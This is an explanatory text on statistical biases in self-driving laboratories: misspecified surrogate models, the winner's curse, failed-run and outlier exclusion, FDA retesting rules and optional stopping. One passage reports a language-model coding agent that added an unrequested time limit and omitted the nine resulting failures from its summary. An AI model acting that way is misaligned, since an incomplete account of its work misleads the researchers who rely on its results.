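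The bias disappeared when Sloman and colleagues made the model assume ten times as much noise. To find out why, they repeated the simulation with the original choice of observations and changed only the noise level in the fitted model. The improvement was almost the same, so it came from more cautious predictions, not better data. This limits what the remedy can do. In the straight-line example, assuming more noise would widen the range of uncertainty around zero, but the line would stay at zero, so the system would still give the wrong answer with less confidence.

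The researchers found the same effects in simulated choices about whether to accept a gamble, where the model assumed one theory of decision-making and the simulated people followed another. However, the link between the size of the model's error and the size of the bias was weaker in these simulations.

The bias from active learning can also help. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively selected data with and without a corrective weight on each data point. The weights improved linear regression, in which a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. But they slightly worsened neural networks with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. A flexible model tends to overfit, so its error on its own training data looks too small. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes the error look too large. The two biases partly cancelled until the weights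 removed the one from active learning.

### Misspecified surrogates in self-driving laboratories

Standard kernels assume that results change equally smoothly everywhere. Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain that real materials often break this assumption, for example at a phase boundary, where a small change in temperature can produce a different crystal structure. The surrogate model then smooths over the jump, underestimates the uncertainty nearby and can direct the search towards misleading regions. Materials laboratories have made little use of models that allow abrupt changes.

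Suppose the temperature robot's catalyst takes on a more active form between 108 and 114 °C, which raises the yield there to 90%. The robot's first readings include 76% at 100 °C and 49% at 120 °C, so a smooth curve predicts about 64% in between. If the length scale is long, the prediction also has a small σ, so the robot may never test that range and could miss the 90% yield.

Several campaigns show that a better surrogate model can speed up the search. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe researchers working on nickel-titanium alloys who built the physics of diffusion into the kernel. Their search came close to the theoretical maximum for the target property within about 15 rounds, while the standard version had not reached the same value after 30. Another group, growing thin films of strontium titanate, kept its search from getting stuck by picking a new prior mean at random before each run,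 and obtained high-quality films after 44 runs.

These campaigns measured how quickly the system found a good material, but not whether its predictions for the remaining settings were correct. The failed dye campaign shows that a real optimizer can settle in a poor region, but it does not show whether the surrogate model, the acquisition function or bad luck was responsible.

Other recent work relies on stored or simulated data. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) examines surrogate models in self-driving laboratories that handle tiny volumes of liquid. It covers how many new measurements a model needs before it is usable under new conditions, and when the laboratory should abandon the model. It uses rows from six public data tables instead of a live instrument.

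Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, ran Bayesian optimization on an artificial five-variable landscape whose true values they knew everywhere. The prediction error stabilized, but the model still ranked the wrong region highest. In a second experiment, they studied 19 campaigns, selected in advance, in which the model ranked a broad, easily reached region above a narrow, remote one that was better. They then built a second landscape that gave the same readings at the same points, but in which the broad region was better. The model gave the same ranking, which was now correct, so no one could distinguish the two cases from the campaign's own data.

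None of this work traces a real laboratory's false claim back to a misspecified surrogate model. To do that, someone would have to measure the regions the optimizer skipped.

### Why the best of ten equal recipes looks better than it is

Even with a perfect surrogate model, the highest reading usually overestimates the true yield. Suppose ten recipes all have a true yield of 70%, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of five points. The best of ten such readings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 77.7%. Repeating the winning recipe would give 70% on average. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of recipes. With 100 equal recipes, the best reading averages 82.5%.

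In practice recipes differ, so part of a winner's lead is real. If the true yields also vary with a standard deviation of five points, the best of ten readings averages 80.9%, while the true yield of that recipe averages 75.4%. Measurement error therefore accounts for half of the recipe's measured lead over the average recipe.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several measures of the winner's curse. One compares the winner's reading with the winner's true value, a gap of 5.4 points in this example. Another compares the reading with the true value of the best recipe, which averages 77.7%, so the gap is 3.2 points. The 5.4-point gap matters to someone who will use the winning recipe and wants to know what yield to expect. Neither gap matters much to someone who only wants to pick a good recipe. When all ten recipes are equal, for example, the overestimate is 7.7 points, but every recipe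 would give the same yield.

A surrogate model with a realistic noise level corrects for some of this luck by predicting a value below an unusually high reading. The operator should report this prediction rather than the highest raw reading. But if the assumed noise is close to zero, the model passes through every reading, and its predictions include the luck. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that software often includes a tiny noise value only to keep the calculations numerically stable. A laboratory that leaves that value unchanged for a noisy experiment loses the correction, and the optimizer can keep returning to a setting that only looked good by chance.

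Misspecification can cause a winner's curse even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of a catalyst. The yield rises steadily with the amount of catalyst, reaches 80% at nine tenths of the maximum amount, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line from zero, fitted to data from the whole range, is within 12 points of the true yield over the first nine tenths, so it looks fairly accurate. But its highest prediction is 76%, at the maximum amount, where the true yield is zero. A single run at the maximum would reveal the error. Testing the line on a held-out half of the data would reveal little, because few of those points would lie near the maximum.

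### Why rejected candidates look worse than they are

An optimizer tends to give more runs to candidates that start well, which biases the averages in the opposite direction. Suppose two catalysts both have a true value of zero, and results are measured in standard deviations of the noise. The system tests each catalyst once, then runs the leader again. On average, the first reading is 0.56 for the leader and −0.56 for the loser. The leader's second reading is zero on average, which lowers its mean to 0.28, while the loser's mean stays at −0.56. The average of the two means is therefore −0.14, below the true value of zero.

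If both catalysts had a true yield of 70% and the noise were five points, the report would show 71.4% for one and 67.2% for the other. A reader might mistake the gap of about four points for a real difference.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that each candidate's mean is too low on average when two conditions hold. First, all else being equal, a higher mean never makes the system less likely to test a candidate again. Second, when the system passes over a candidate, that candidate's results do not affect which of the others it chooses. The exception is a candidate whose number of runs does not depend on its own results. The bias arises because a candidate with unlucky early results often gets no further runs to correct its mean, while one with lucky early results does.

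This is consistent with the winner's curse. The mean of a catalyst we name in advance will be too low on average over many campaigns, but if we pick the top-ranked catalyst at the end, its mean will usually be too high.

In simulations of 8 to 40 runs with two or five candidates, Nie and colleagues found average biases of −0.25 to −0.37 noise units. Their second condition does not fit a Gaussian process well, because a reading at one temperature changes the predictions at nearby temperatures. The proof applies more directly to separate options, such as a list of unrelated catalysts. An operator comparing such options has reason to be wary of any that received only one or two runs.

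### Random check runs and tests of the model's fit

Random runs with predictions recorded in advance can expose a misspecified surrogate model as well as a wrong theory. In the straight-line example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a random run has an 84% chance of landing where the true curve is more than three standard deviations above the line. With two random runs, the chance that at least one lands there is 97%.

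For every check run, the operator calculates

(reading − prediction) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

where s is again the measurement noise. If the model is right, about 95% of these values lie between −2 and 2. Over ten check runs, the sum of their squares should exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time.

In the same example, the check runs improve the fit only slightly when the operator mixes them into the other data. With 18 runs at the ends and two at random, the fitted line rises from zero to only about 0.07 on average, while the best line is at 0.67. The random runs show that the model is wrong, and someone then has to replace it.

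Most check runs will produce poor recipes, and finding a narrow feature takes many of them. The robot would need 30 random runs to have a 90% chance of finding the window between 108 and 114 °C. Fourteen evenly spaced runs would be certain to land in it at least once, so even spacing is better with only one variable. With ten ingredients, an even grid would need far too many runs.

If the operator has a specific doubt, the check should test it directly. Zhang, Ren and colleagues found that a few observations chosen to test a wrong ranking corrected it better than the same number of general observations. But they already knew which ranking to doubt, and they do not offer a general way to find unknown errors.

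Testing the model's fit on data the campaign already has requires no extra runs. The usual method compares how far the readings fall from the model's predictions with how much repeat readings at the same setting vary. Sloman and colleagues recommend tests for misspecification, but such a test can miss it when the system chose all the data. With runs at only two settings, a straight line can pass through both averages exactly, so no test of fit can reject it. The laboratory needs readings from at least three settings to test the line.

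Some newer methods choose runs in ways that protect against model error. Tang and colleagues propose an acquisition function that also favors runs that represent the whole range or are likely to offset the model's error. In their experiments, it performed better than choosing runs for information alone. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a method that performs about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a method that plans for the worst case within a set limit on how wrong the model can be. That limit is an assumption, so these methods don't remove the need for check runs.

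### Weighting runs by their probability of selection

If the system chooses its runs partly at random and records the probability of each choice, the operator can correct for uneven sampling afterwards. Runs at settings the system favoured count for less, and runs at settings it rarely chose count for more. Farquhar and colleagues give this weight for the m-th of M runs from a list of N possible ones:

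weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the system chose that run. If every remaining run was equally likely, each weight is 1.

Suppose a system makes 10 runs from a list of 100 recipes. Each time, it follows the acquisition function with 90% probability and picks at random otherwise. The first run has a weight of about 0.1 if it is the acquisition function's choice and about 9.2 if it is any other recipe, so one random run can count as much as 91 optimized ones. The weighted average is correct over many campaigns, but in one short campaign it depends heavily on one or two readings.

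Nie and colleagues found that a similar method removed the bias in the candidates' means but raised the mean squared error to between 244% and 399% of the uncorrected value. Weighting also fails if some settings had no chance of selection. Standard Bayesian optimization always picks the setting with the highest score, so the laboratory has to build in some randomness before the campaign begins. Farquhar and colleagues consider the weights most useful for evaluating a finished model, where they usually help and overfitting no longer complicates their effect.

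### Repeating the best candidate

The most direct correction for the winner's curse is to run the winner again and report only the new readings. Suppose the operator repeats the best of the ten equal recipes three times. Over many campaigns, these repeats average 70%, the true value. Averaging them with the original 77.7% gives 71.9%, which is still too high because it includes the lucky first reading.

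With noise of five points, four repeats give a 95% margin of about five points either way, and narrowing that to two points takes 24 repeats. The temperature robot's noise is two points, so four repeats are enough for a margin of two points. If the claim is that one recipe beats another, both need fresh runs, because the losing recipe's original mean is probably too low.

The operator should also check whether the software permits repeats. Some laboratories exclude settings they have already tried so that every run explores something new, but then the optimizer cannot retest an apparent winner. Noisy experiments also need repeats during the search. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search through 720 battery electrolytes in which identical cells lasted for very different numbers of charging cycles. The researchers tested selected recipes repeatedly and evaluated each of the top five in five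 separate cells. Those recipes averaged about 200 to 235 cycles, compared with 60 to 185 for three published ones. Averaging five cells reduces the noise by more than half, so a recipe is less likely to rank first by luck.

A laboratory that needs unbiased values for every candidate can make two runs at each step, using one to guide the search and the other only for the final estimate. Nie and colleagues found that, for the same total number of runs, this raised the mean squared error to between 101% and 135% of the uncorrected value, because half the data was not used in the estimates. They also developed a statistical correction that accounts for the selection rule. It removed most of the bias and reduced the error to between 40% and 99% of the uncorrected value, but it requires an exact description of the rule and some added randomness in every choice. For most campaigns, fresh repeats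 of the top two candidates are simpler, and they remain valid even if the surrogate model was wrong.

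## Deciding which runs count: failures, outliers and repeat measurements

Fresh repeats of a winning recipe correct the winner's curse only if the laboratory counts all of them. If it makes four repeats with a noise of five points and drops the lowest as a suspected fault, the mean of the other three will overstate the true yield by 1.7 points on average. Automated laboratories lose and discard runs for many reasons, most of them sensible, and software often decides which to discard before anyone sees the data.

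### How runs disappear

A run can be lost when a robot jams or spills a sample, when a time limit cuts it off, or when a quality check rejects it after it finishes. An outlier filter deletes readings that lie far from the rest, and a repeat measurement may overwrite the first. Analysis scripts also crash on unexpected data. Suppose a script measures the width of the product's peak and crashes when there is no peak. If four of ten runs make no product and the other six average a 50% yield, the average in the results file will be 50% instead of 30%.

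Some bad runs look normal, so a laboratory cannot solve the problem by keeping every run. *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, warns that a robot's own log may not flag a physical failure during a run. The surrogate model then learns from the bad reading, which affects the runs it proposes next. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that an automated workflow can finish "successfully" and still produce systematically biased results.

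Language-model agents can lose runs by adding code that nobody requested. In *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, Braun describes an agent that added a 30-second time limit to a simulation. Nine of 20 cases hit the limit, and the agent did not mention them in its summary. The agent could not explain why it had added the limit, but Braun suspects that an earlier warning about slow database queries had influenced it.

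Slow cases may well differ from fast ones, so the 11 that finished are not a fair sample. If ten of them had succeeded, the agent could have reported a success rate of 91%. The rate for all 20 cases would be between 50%, if all nine missing cases failed, and 95%, if all nine succeeded.

Human researchers also leave out data without saying so. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, examined psychology articles that did not report removing any data. In 41% of them, the stated sample size did not match the number of data points implied by the statistical tests. In 60% of the animal-experiment articles reviewed in *Statistical practice and transparent reporting in the neurosciences*, reviewers could not tell whether any animals had died or left the study.

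### When a missing run changes the answer

Suppose the chemist makes ten runs with an additive and ten without, and the additive has no effect. If each group loses one run at random, the uncertainty about the difference grows by about 5%, but the expected difference is still zero.

Suppose the group with the additive loses its lowest run and the other group loses its highest. The lowest of ten readings is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so removing it raises the mean of the remaining nine by 1.54 ÷ 9, or 0.17 standard deviations. Removing the highest reading from the other group lowers its mean by the same amount. Together, the two exclusions create a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations between groups that do not differ.

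An ordinary quality check can cause exclusions like these if it compares each reading with the surrogate model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that the additive raises yield, the check will flag low yields with the additive and high yields without it, and so remove the readings that could have corrected the model.

The effect on false positives can be large even in a small experiment. With three runs in each group and no real effect, all three yields with the additive will be the highest in 5% of experiments. Suppose the chemist instead makes four runs in each group, drops the lowest yield with the additive and the highest without it, and applies the same test to the remaining six. When the eight original yields are ranked, the two groups can be arranged in 70 equally likely ways, and 17 of these pass the test. The false-positive rate is therefore 24%, although the reported p-value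 is still 0.05. Dropping one run from each group at random would have left the rate at 5%.

*Where Have All the Rodents Gone?* (Holman, Piper and colleagues, 2016) simulated animal experiments with small samples. Losing animals at random made real effects harder to detect, while removing them in a biased way, including as outliers, sharply increased false positives.

Losing runs is less harmful when the chance of losing one depends only on the settings. If half of all runs at 120 °C fail because a seal melts, the surrogate model has less data there, so its predictions are more uncertain, but they are not biased as long as the failures are unrelated to the yield. If a filter instead removes the lower readings at 120 °C, the predicted yield there will be too high.

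### Outlier filters and false positives

The most common outlier filter in psychology removes readings more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. Researchers can calculate the mean and standard deviation for each group separately or for all the readings together.

Filtering outliers from each group separately makes the readings look less noisy than they are, so chance differences between groups look more convincing. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, cites simulations by Bakker and Wicherts in which filtering raised the false-positive rate to as much as 20% in a test designed for 5%. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, therefore argued that a filter should ignore which group a reading belongs to. In André's simulations, filtering all the readings together never raised the false-positive rate.

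Karch found that a blind filter can still distort the result. If the additive works, most of the highest readings come from runs with it and most of the lowest from runs without it, so the filter removes high readings from one group and low readings from the other. This makes the additive look less effective. In one simulation, the true difference was 0.8 standard deviations and the filter removed readings more than two standard deviations from the mean. The estimated difference was 18% too small on average, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 56% of the time.

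A blind filter can also create a false effect when one group varies more than the other. Karch simulated groups with no true difference in which one had four times the variance of the other. The false-positive rate was 5% to 7% without a filter and 5% to 100% with one, although the increase was slight for normally distributed data. An additive that made yields more variable without improving them could therefore appear to work.

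No single filter is right for every experiment. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination* defends filtering each group separately when a common filter would make selection bias worse. Karch accepts removing readings known to be wrong, but not readings that are only extreme, and recommends statistical methods that extreme readings affect less. For example, the yields 5, 79, 80, 80 and 81% have a mean of 65% but a median of 80%, so the median can summarise them without anyone deciding whether the 5% was a fault.

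### How self-driving laboratories handle failed runs

An optimizer needs data on failures too. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that if a laboratory discards failed syntheses, Bayesian optimization may keep proposing similar conditions, because nothing in its data shows that they are bad.

Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, gave each failed run the worst value observed so far, a method they call "floor padding". They used it to grow thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic material for electronics, and scored each film by how much its electrical resistance fell between room temperature and 4 kelvin. A larger fall indicates a purer film. One of the first five recipes did not form the material, so they gave it a score of 13.1, the lowest of the other four. The search reached 80.1 in 35 runs, a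 record for films of this material stretched in the same way.

In an earlier study, the group searched only conditions that had already produced the material. Floor padding let them search beyond those conditions, where there could have been better recipes.

They also compared floor padding with fixed penalties on two simulated landscapes. The fixed penalty that gave the fastest early progress on one landscape worked poorly on the other. Floor padding made fast early progress on both without tuning, though a fixed penalty found a better final result on one of them. Each method had only five attempts per landscape.

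Another approach is to train a second model to predict the probability that a run will work, and multiply the acquisition function by it. A recipe with an expected improvement of two points and a 30% chance of working then scores 0.6, lower than the 0.9 for a recipe with an expected improvement of one point and a 90% chance. In the simulations, adding such a model tended to slow the search. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that it can make an optimizer too cautious when the best conditions lie close to ones that fail.

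A penalty makes sense only if the recipe caused the failure. Suppose a tube blocks by chance while the temperature robot is testing 85 °C, the true optimum. If the robot records the worst yield so far, 33%, the surrogate model will predict poor yields around 85 °C, and the search may move away from that temperature. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise laboratories to measure again or treat the run separately when equipment or analysis was at fault. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) similarly distinguishes a scientific negative result, where a valid experiment does not produce the desired material, from an operational failure, such as a blocked line or failed transfer. A penalty value is not a measurement, so it should not go into a reported average.

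After a crash or restart, the software behind *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a self-driving laboratory run by language-model agents, keeps every unfinished run visible and marks it as failed, with a message explaining what happened. Such a failure is not evidence about the recipe, so an optimizer should not treat it as a bad result. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends that systems use failed trials, instead of skipping them, to update their models of what is feasible.

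It can be hard to tell whether a fault is related to the outcome. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes building a laboratory at Argonne to find solvents in which charged battery molecules last a long time. The molecules react with air, which leaked into early versions of the equipment through the punctured seals of sample vials and the film covering the sample plates. The most stable solutions need the longest tests, so they would also have had the longest exposure to air. A slow leak could therefore hide the solvents the laboratory was built to find.

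Other faults depended on the solvent. Some solvents dissolved the plastic plates, and condensation from volatile ones collected under the seal and shifted the spectra. A filter that deleted odd spectra would have removed those from volatile solvents more often than others. Robertson and colleagues instead developed a way to correct the shifted spectra, shook the plates between readings and later switched to glass-coated plates. Their article describes these fixes but not which readings the laboratory excluded or how it entered failed runs into its models.

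### Missing failures in the scientific literature

Chemists call unpublished failed reactions "dark reactions". Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, recovered such reactions from their laboratory's old notebooks. They trained a model on the failures and the successes to predict which conditions will produce crystals of compounds called vanadium selenites. When they tried organic ingredients new to these reactions, the model's predictions of success were right 89% of the time, and the model outperformed the chemists' usual strategies.

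Old notebooks contain no results for experiments that nobody tried. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) found that chemists making related materials repeatedly used a few popular ingredients. They then ran 548 randomly generated experiments and found no link between an ingredient's popularity and its success. Models trained on a smaller set of random experiments outperformed models trained on a larger set chosen by people.

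Published papers contain even fewer failures than notebooks, and AI systems learn from published papers. Suppose 25 of 200 additives pass a test, and journals publish all 25 successes but only 35 of the 175 failures. A system that reads the literature will find 25 successes among 60 results, a success rate of 42% instead of the true 12.5%. If it uses that rate as its prior for a new additive, it will accept weak evidence too easily.

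Chauhan, in *Dead Science Walking*, calls this distortion the "null result gap" and estimates it at about 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan also estimates that an AI system that automatically retrieves papers, generates hypotheses and evaluates them could make the distortion 2.18 times as large. These are all rough estimates rather than measurements of a working system. Chauhan proposes, among other remedies, building databases of null results for training AI. A self-driving laboratory could contribute to one with little extra work, because it already records its runs digitally.

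### When a repeat may replace a result

Repeating suspicious runs causes bias if the laboratory repeats only those with disappointing results. Suppose a recipe has a true yield of 70% and the noise is five points. If the laboratory replaces every reading below 65% with a second reading, the average rises to 71.2%.

This temptation is strong for drug manufacturers, because a failed test can mean throwing away a whole batch. Suppose a drug must contain at least 90% of the stated amount of its active ingredient, a batch contains 89%, and each test is typically off by one percentage point. The batch will pass a single test 16% of the time. If the manufacturer can test up to ten times and stop at the first pass, the batch will pass 82% of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls repeating tests until a batch passes "testing into compliance".

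The FDA describes a better procedure in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). An out-of-specification result falls outside the limits set for the product. The laboratory first checks its calculations, instruments and reference materials for errors. If possible, it does this before discarding the prepared sample, so it can test its explanations on the same material. If it finds no clear error, the manufacturer starts a wider investigation that includes the production process.

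This investigation may include retesting the original sample, preferably by a second analyst. The manufacturer must decide the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it after seeing the results. A retest can replace the first result only if the laboratory has found and documented an error that explains it, and even then the original data stay on file. Without a documented error, every result counts in the decision about the batch.

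The guidance cites a 1993 ruling by the US District Court for the District of New Jersey in *United States v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. When a chemical test failed and Barr could not find a laboratory error, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch when the average also passed. Under this rule, results of 89, 91 and 91% would pass a limit of 90%, even though differences that small could come from the test's imprecision.

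The court rejected the rule because two passes out of three are not enough to outweigh an unexplained failure. It ordered the recall of a batch of painkillers that Barr had released after two passing retests. But it allowed another batch to stay on the market because Barr had documented the suspected errors in the first test and repeated it with the correct reference standards. The court also rejected the government's strictest position, that a single failing result always disqualifies a batch. In its view, three passes out of four or five out of six would not outweigh an unexplained failure, but seven out of eight might.

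In an example from the FDA's guidance, the first test gives 89.5%, just below the 90% limit, and seven retests give between 98.8 and 99.1%. If a full investigation finds no problem, the manufacturer may conclude that the first result did not reflect the quality of the batch. The guidance also warns against relying on averages. Results of 89, 90 and 91% and results of 80, 85 and 105% both average 90%, but the first set tends to confirm the failure, while the wide spread of the second suggests that the test is unreliable.

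A research laboratory should not copy this procedure's focus on failing results. Manufacturers investigate failures because their main danger is selling a bad drug, but a laboratory searching for high yields is more likely to be misled by results that are too high. Suppose faults affect 10% of its runs and are equally likely to raise or lower the yield by 20 points. If the laboratory investigates only low yields and correctly removes every run with a fault that lowered the result, the average of the remaining runs will be about one point too high. Each exclusion is justified, but the runs with faults that raised the yield are still in the average.

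### Writing an exclusion rule

An exclusion rule states when the laboratory will leave a run out of the analysis. It should rely on evidence other than the result itself. The temperature robot's rule relies on the result, because it treats any yield below 40% as a sign of a blocked tube and discards it. A pressure reading would be better evidence of a blockage, and the robot should apply the same pressure limit to every run, including those with excellent yields.

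Where possible, researchers should also decide whether a run counts before they see its result. The FDA tells analysts not to finish a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result. A robot can likewise stop a run as soon as a sensor detects a fault. If the fault is discovered only later, a person or program without access to the yield should decide whether to exclude the run.

The rule must also specify what happens next, which depends on the cause:

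| What happened | What the laboratory does | What the optimizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| A fault unrelated to the recipe stopped the run | Repeats the run | Nothing until the repeat is finished |
| The recipe clogged the equipment or made no usable product | Counts the recipe as a failure | A penalty value or a "failed" label |
| The instrument failed but the sample is intact | Measures the same sample again | The new reading |
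| The reading looks odd but nobody can find a cause | Keeps it and makes a fixed number of repeats | All the readings |

The laboratory keeps every original run in its records so that an auditor can later check whether exclusions were related to outcomes. If excluding runs could affect the conclusion, the report should give the result both with and without them. When a run has no reading, the report can instead give the best and worst cases, as with the nine missing simulations.

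Finally, the rule should limit how many runs the system can exclude before a person steps in. If tubes normally block in 3% of runs, three or more blockages in 20 runs would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If that happens, the operator should pause the campaign and find out whether the recipes are causing the blockages.

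## Deciding when to stop the campaign

A laboratory that counts every run can still bias its result by choosing when to stop. Optional stopping means using the data so far to decide whether to collect more. A closed-loop system checks the data after every run, so it has many chances to stop when the results happen to look favorable.

### Why repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose the chemist tests an additive that has no effect, using pairs of runs, one with the additive and one without. After every ten pairs, the robot calculates a p-value, and it reports an effect as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. A single test would give a false positive 5% of the time, but because the robot tests repeatedly, its chance of reporting a false effect is higher than 5%.

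In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly these errors build up. With evenly spaced looks at the data, the false-positive rate is about 8% for two looks, 14% for five and 19% for ten. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% for five separate additives because successive looks share much of their data. McPherson brought the problem to doctors' attention in a 1974 note (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies with 100 looks each and found a false-positive rate of 37.6%.

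With no limit on the number of runs, the false positive rate approaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes in a discussion of online experiments. The robot would eventually report an effect for any useless additive. Suppose it tests for an effect after 100 pairs and again after 10,000. The first 100 pairs make up only 1% of the larger sample, so the second test is nearly independent of the first and has almost the same 5% chance of a false positive, even if the first test found nothing. The same is true at a million pairs, and at every hundredfold increase after that.

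### Why early stops exaggerate real effects

Suppose the additive truly raises the yield by one point, and the estimate at the first look has a standard error of one point. The robot stops for a benefit at that look only if the estimate is above 1.96 points. This happens in about 17% of campaigns, and their estimates average 2.5 points. The overestimate is another case of the winner's curse, in which the robot selects a stopping time instead of a recipe.

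Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million medical trials, typically with about 500 patients and one early look. Even with a strict threshold for stopping, the 47,174 trials that stopped early had a median observed risk reduction of 55%, compared with a true median of 39%. In simulated trials with over 9,000 patients, the typical overestimate was about two percentage points. Real trials that stopped early overstate the benefit by roughly 30% on average, according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*. A strict threshold therefore limits false positives but doesn't make the estimate accurate, so a small campaign that stops early needs fresh runs to measure the effect size.

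### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that the chemist's plans should affect the conclusion. Suppose the run with the additive has the higher yield in 9 of 12 pairs and the lower yield in the 12th. If the chemist had planned to make 12 pairs, the p-value is 0.073. If the plan was to continue until the additive run had the lower yield three times, the p-value is 0.033, so the same results are significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan.

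The Bayesian argument has three premises:

1. Data should affect our view of a hypothesis only through the likelihood, which is the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true.
2. The decision to stop depends only on the recorded results. Given those results, the chance of stopping is therefore the same whichever hypothesis is true.
3. A factor that is the same for every hypothesis cancels out when we compare them.

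If the additive wins each pair with probability θ, the likelihood is 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ under the second. Each constant cancels when the posterior is normalized, so both plans lead to the same posterior. In *Continuous Learning from Data* (2017), the statistician Frank Harrell quotes a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who found it "entirely appropriate" to collect data until a point is proven or disproven.

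The second premise can fail in a laboratory. If an operator stops the campaign because a sample has turned brown, and nobody records the colour, the decision depends on evidence that the analysis leaves out.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder supported the argument with a simulation. He generated 20,000 datasets with no effect and 20,000 in which he drew the size of the effect from the prior. He stopped sampling when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among datasets that ended with the same odds, the ratio of those generated under one hypothesis to those generated under the other roughly matched the odds, so the odds were still accurate despite the optional stopping.

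### Two replies to the Bayesian case

Rouder's result depends on real effects being distributed as the prior assumes. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) ran similar simulations in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, but used one plausible effect size instead of drawing sizes from the prior. The odds were slightly wrong when the sample size was fixed, and with optional stopping they were much too high in the datasets where sampling stopped early.

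Researchers often choose a prior for convenience, without believing it. De Heide and Grünwald give the example of maize that normally grows to two metres, for which a standard default prior implies a chance of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertiliser will raise the average height to eight metres or more. They also asked several Bayesians to accept a bet that followed from another default prior, and most refused. Self-driving laboratories have the same problem, because operators often choose a surrogate model's kernel for convenience.

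The other reply concerns how often a laboratory will make a false claim. Suppose the robot starts with a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely, and stops when it is 97.5% sure that the additive helps or 97.5% sure that it harms. With normally distributed noise of known size, this is the same rule as stopping at a p-value of 0.05, so five looks still give a false-positive rate of 14%. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* likewise found that, in simulated medical trials, stopping on a posterior probability pushed the false-positive rate well above 5% when there was more than one early look.

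A Bayesian can reply that this rate covers only useless additives, while a chemist wants to know what share of the reported additives work. That share depends on the prior, as in the earlier example of 200 additives. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains much of the dispute by separating three meanings of the claim that a Bayesian method can handle optional stopping. The claim may mean that the stopping rule doesn't change the result, that the stated odds match how often the hypothesis is true, or that the method limits false positives.

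Stopping a campaign because of its results so far doesn't change how the Bayesian posterior is calculated, and the posterior odds remain accurate if the prior is realistic. A prior chosen for convenience can make the odds misleading, and even a correct posterior doesn't by itself limit false positives. An operator who has good data on how often additives work can rely on the posterior. An operator who must convince people with different priors also needs a limit on false positives.

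### How optimizers decide to stop

An optimizer usually stops for reasons that have nothing to do with testing a hypothesis:

| Stopping rule | The search ends when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | It has made a fixed number of runs | The best region may still be untested |
| Stagnation | The best reading has not improved for a set number of runs | A lucky reading is hard to beat |
| Small expected improvement | No untried setting scores above a threshold | The surrogate model may be wrong or too confident |
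| Regret bound | The best setting found is probably close to the true optimum | The probability usually comes from the surrogate model |
| Target reached | A reading meets the stated goal | Noise alone can produce that reading |

A fixed budget is the most common stopping rule, according to *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025). It prevents a lucky reading from ending the campaign early, but it does not guarantee a good result.

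Expected improvement is a more informative signal. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that it shrinks towards zero as the search approaches the optimum, if the surrogate model becomes accurate. But noise can also shrink it. In the earlier example with a best reading of 80%, expected improvement was 1.08 points at 86 °C and 0.23 at 115 °C. If one lucky reading raised the best to 83% and the predictions stayed the same, expected improvement would fall to 0.01 and 0.09. A robot set to stop below 0.1 would then stop without trying 115 °C. As when reporting a winner, the model's prediction is a safer benchmark than the highest raw reading.

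Regret is the gap between the best possible value and the best value the search has found. In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, Wilson (2024) proposes stopping when the model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that a setting's value is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible value. The temperature robot, for example, could draw 1,000 possible yield curves from its surrogate model. If the yield at 87 °C is within one point of the curve's maximum on at least 950 of them, the search can stop with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

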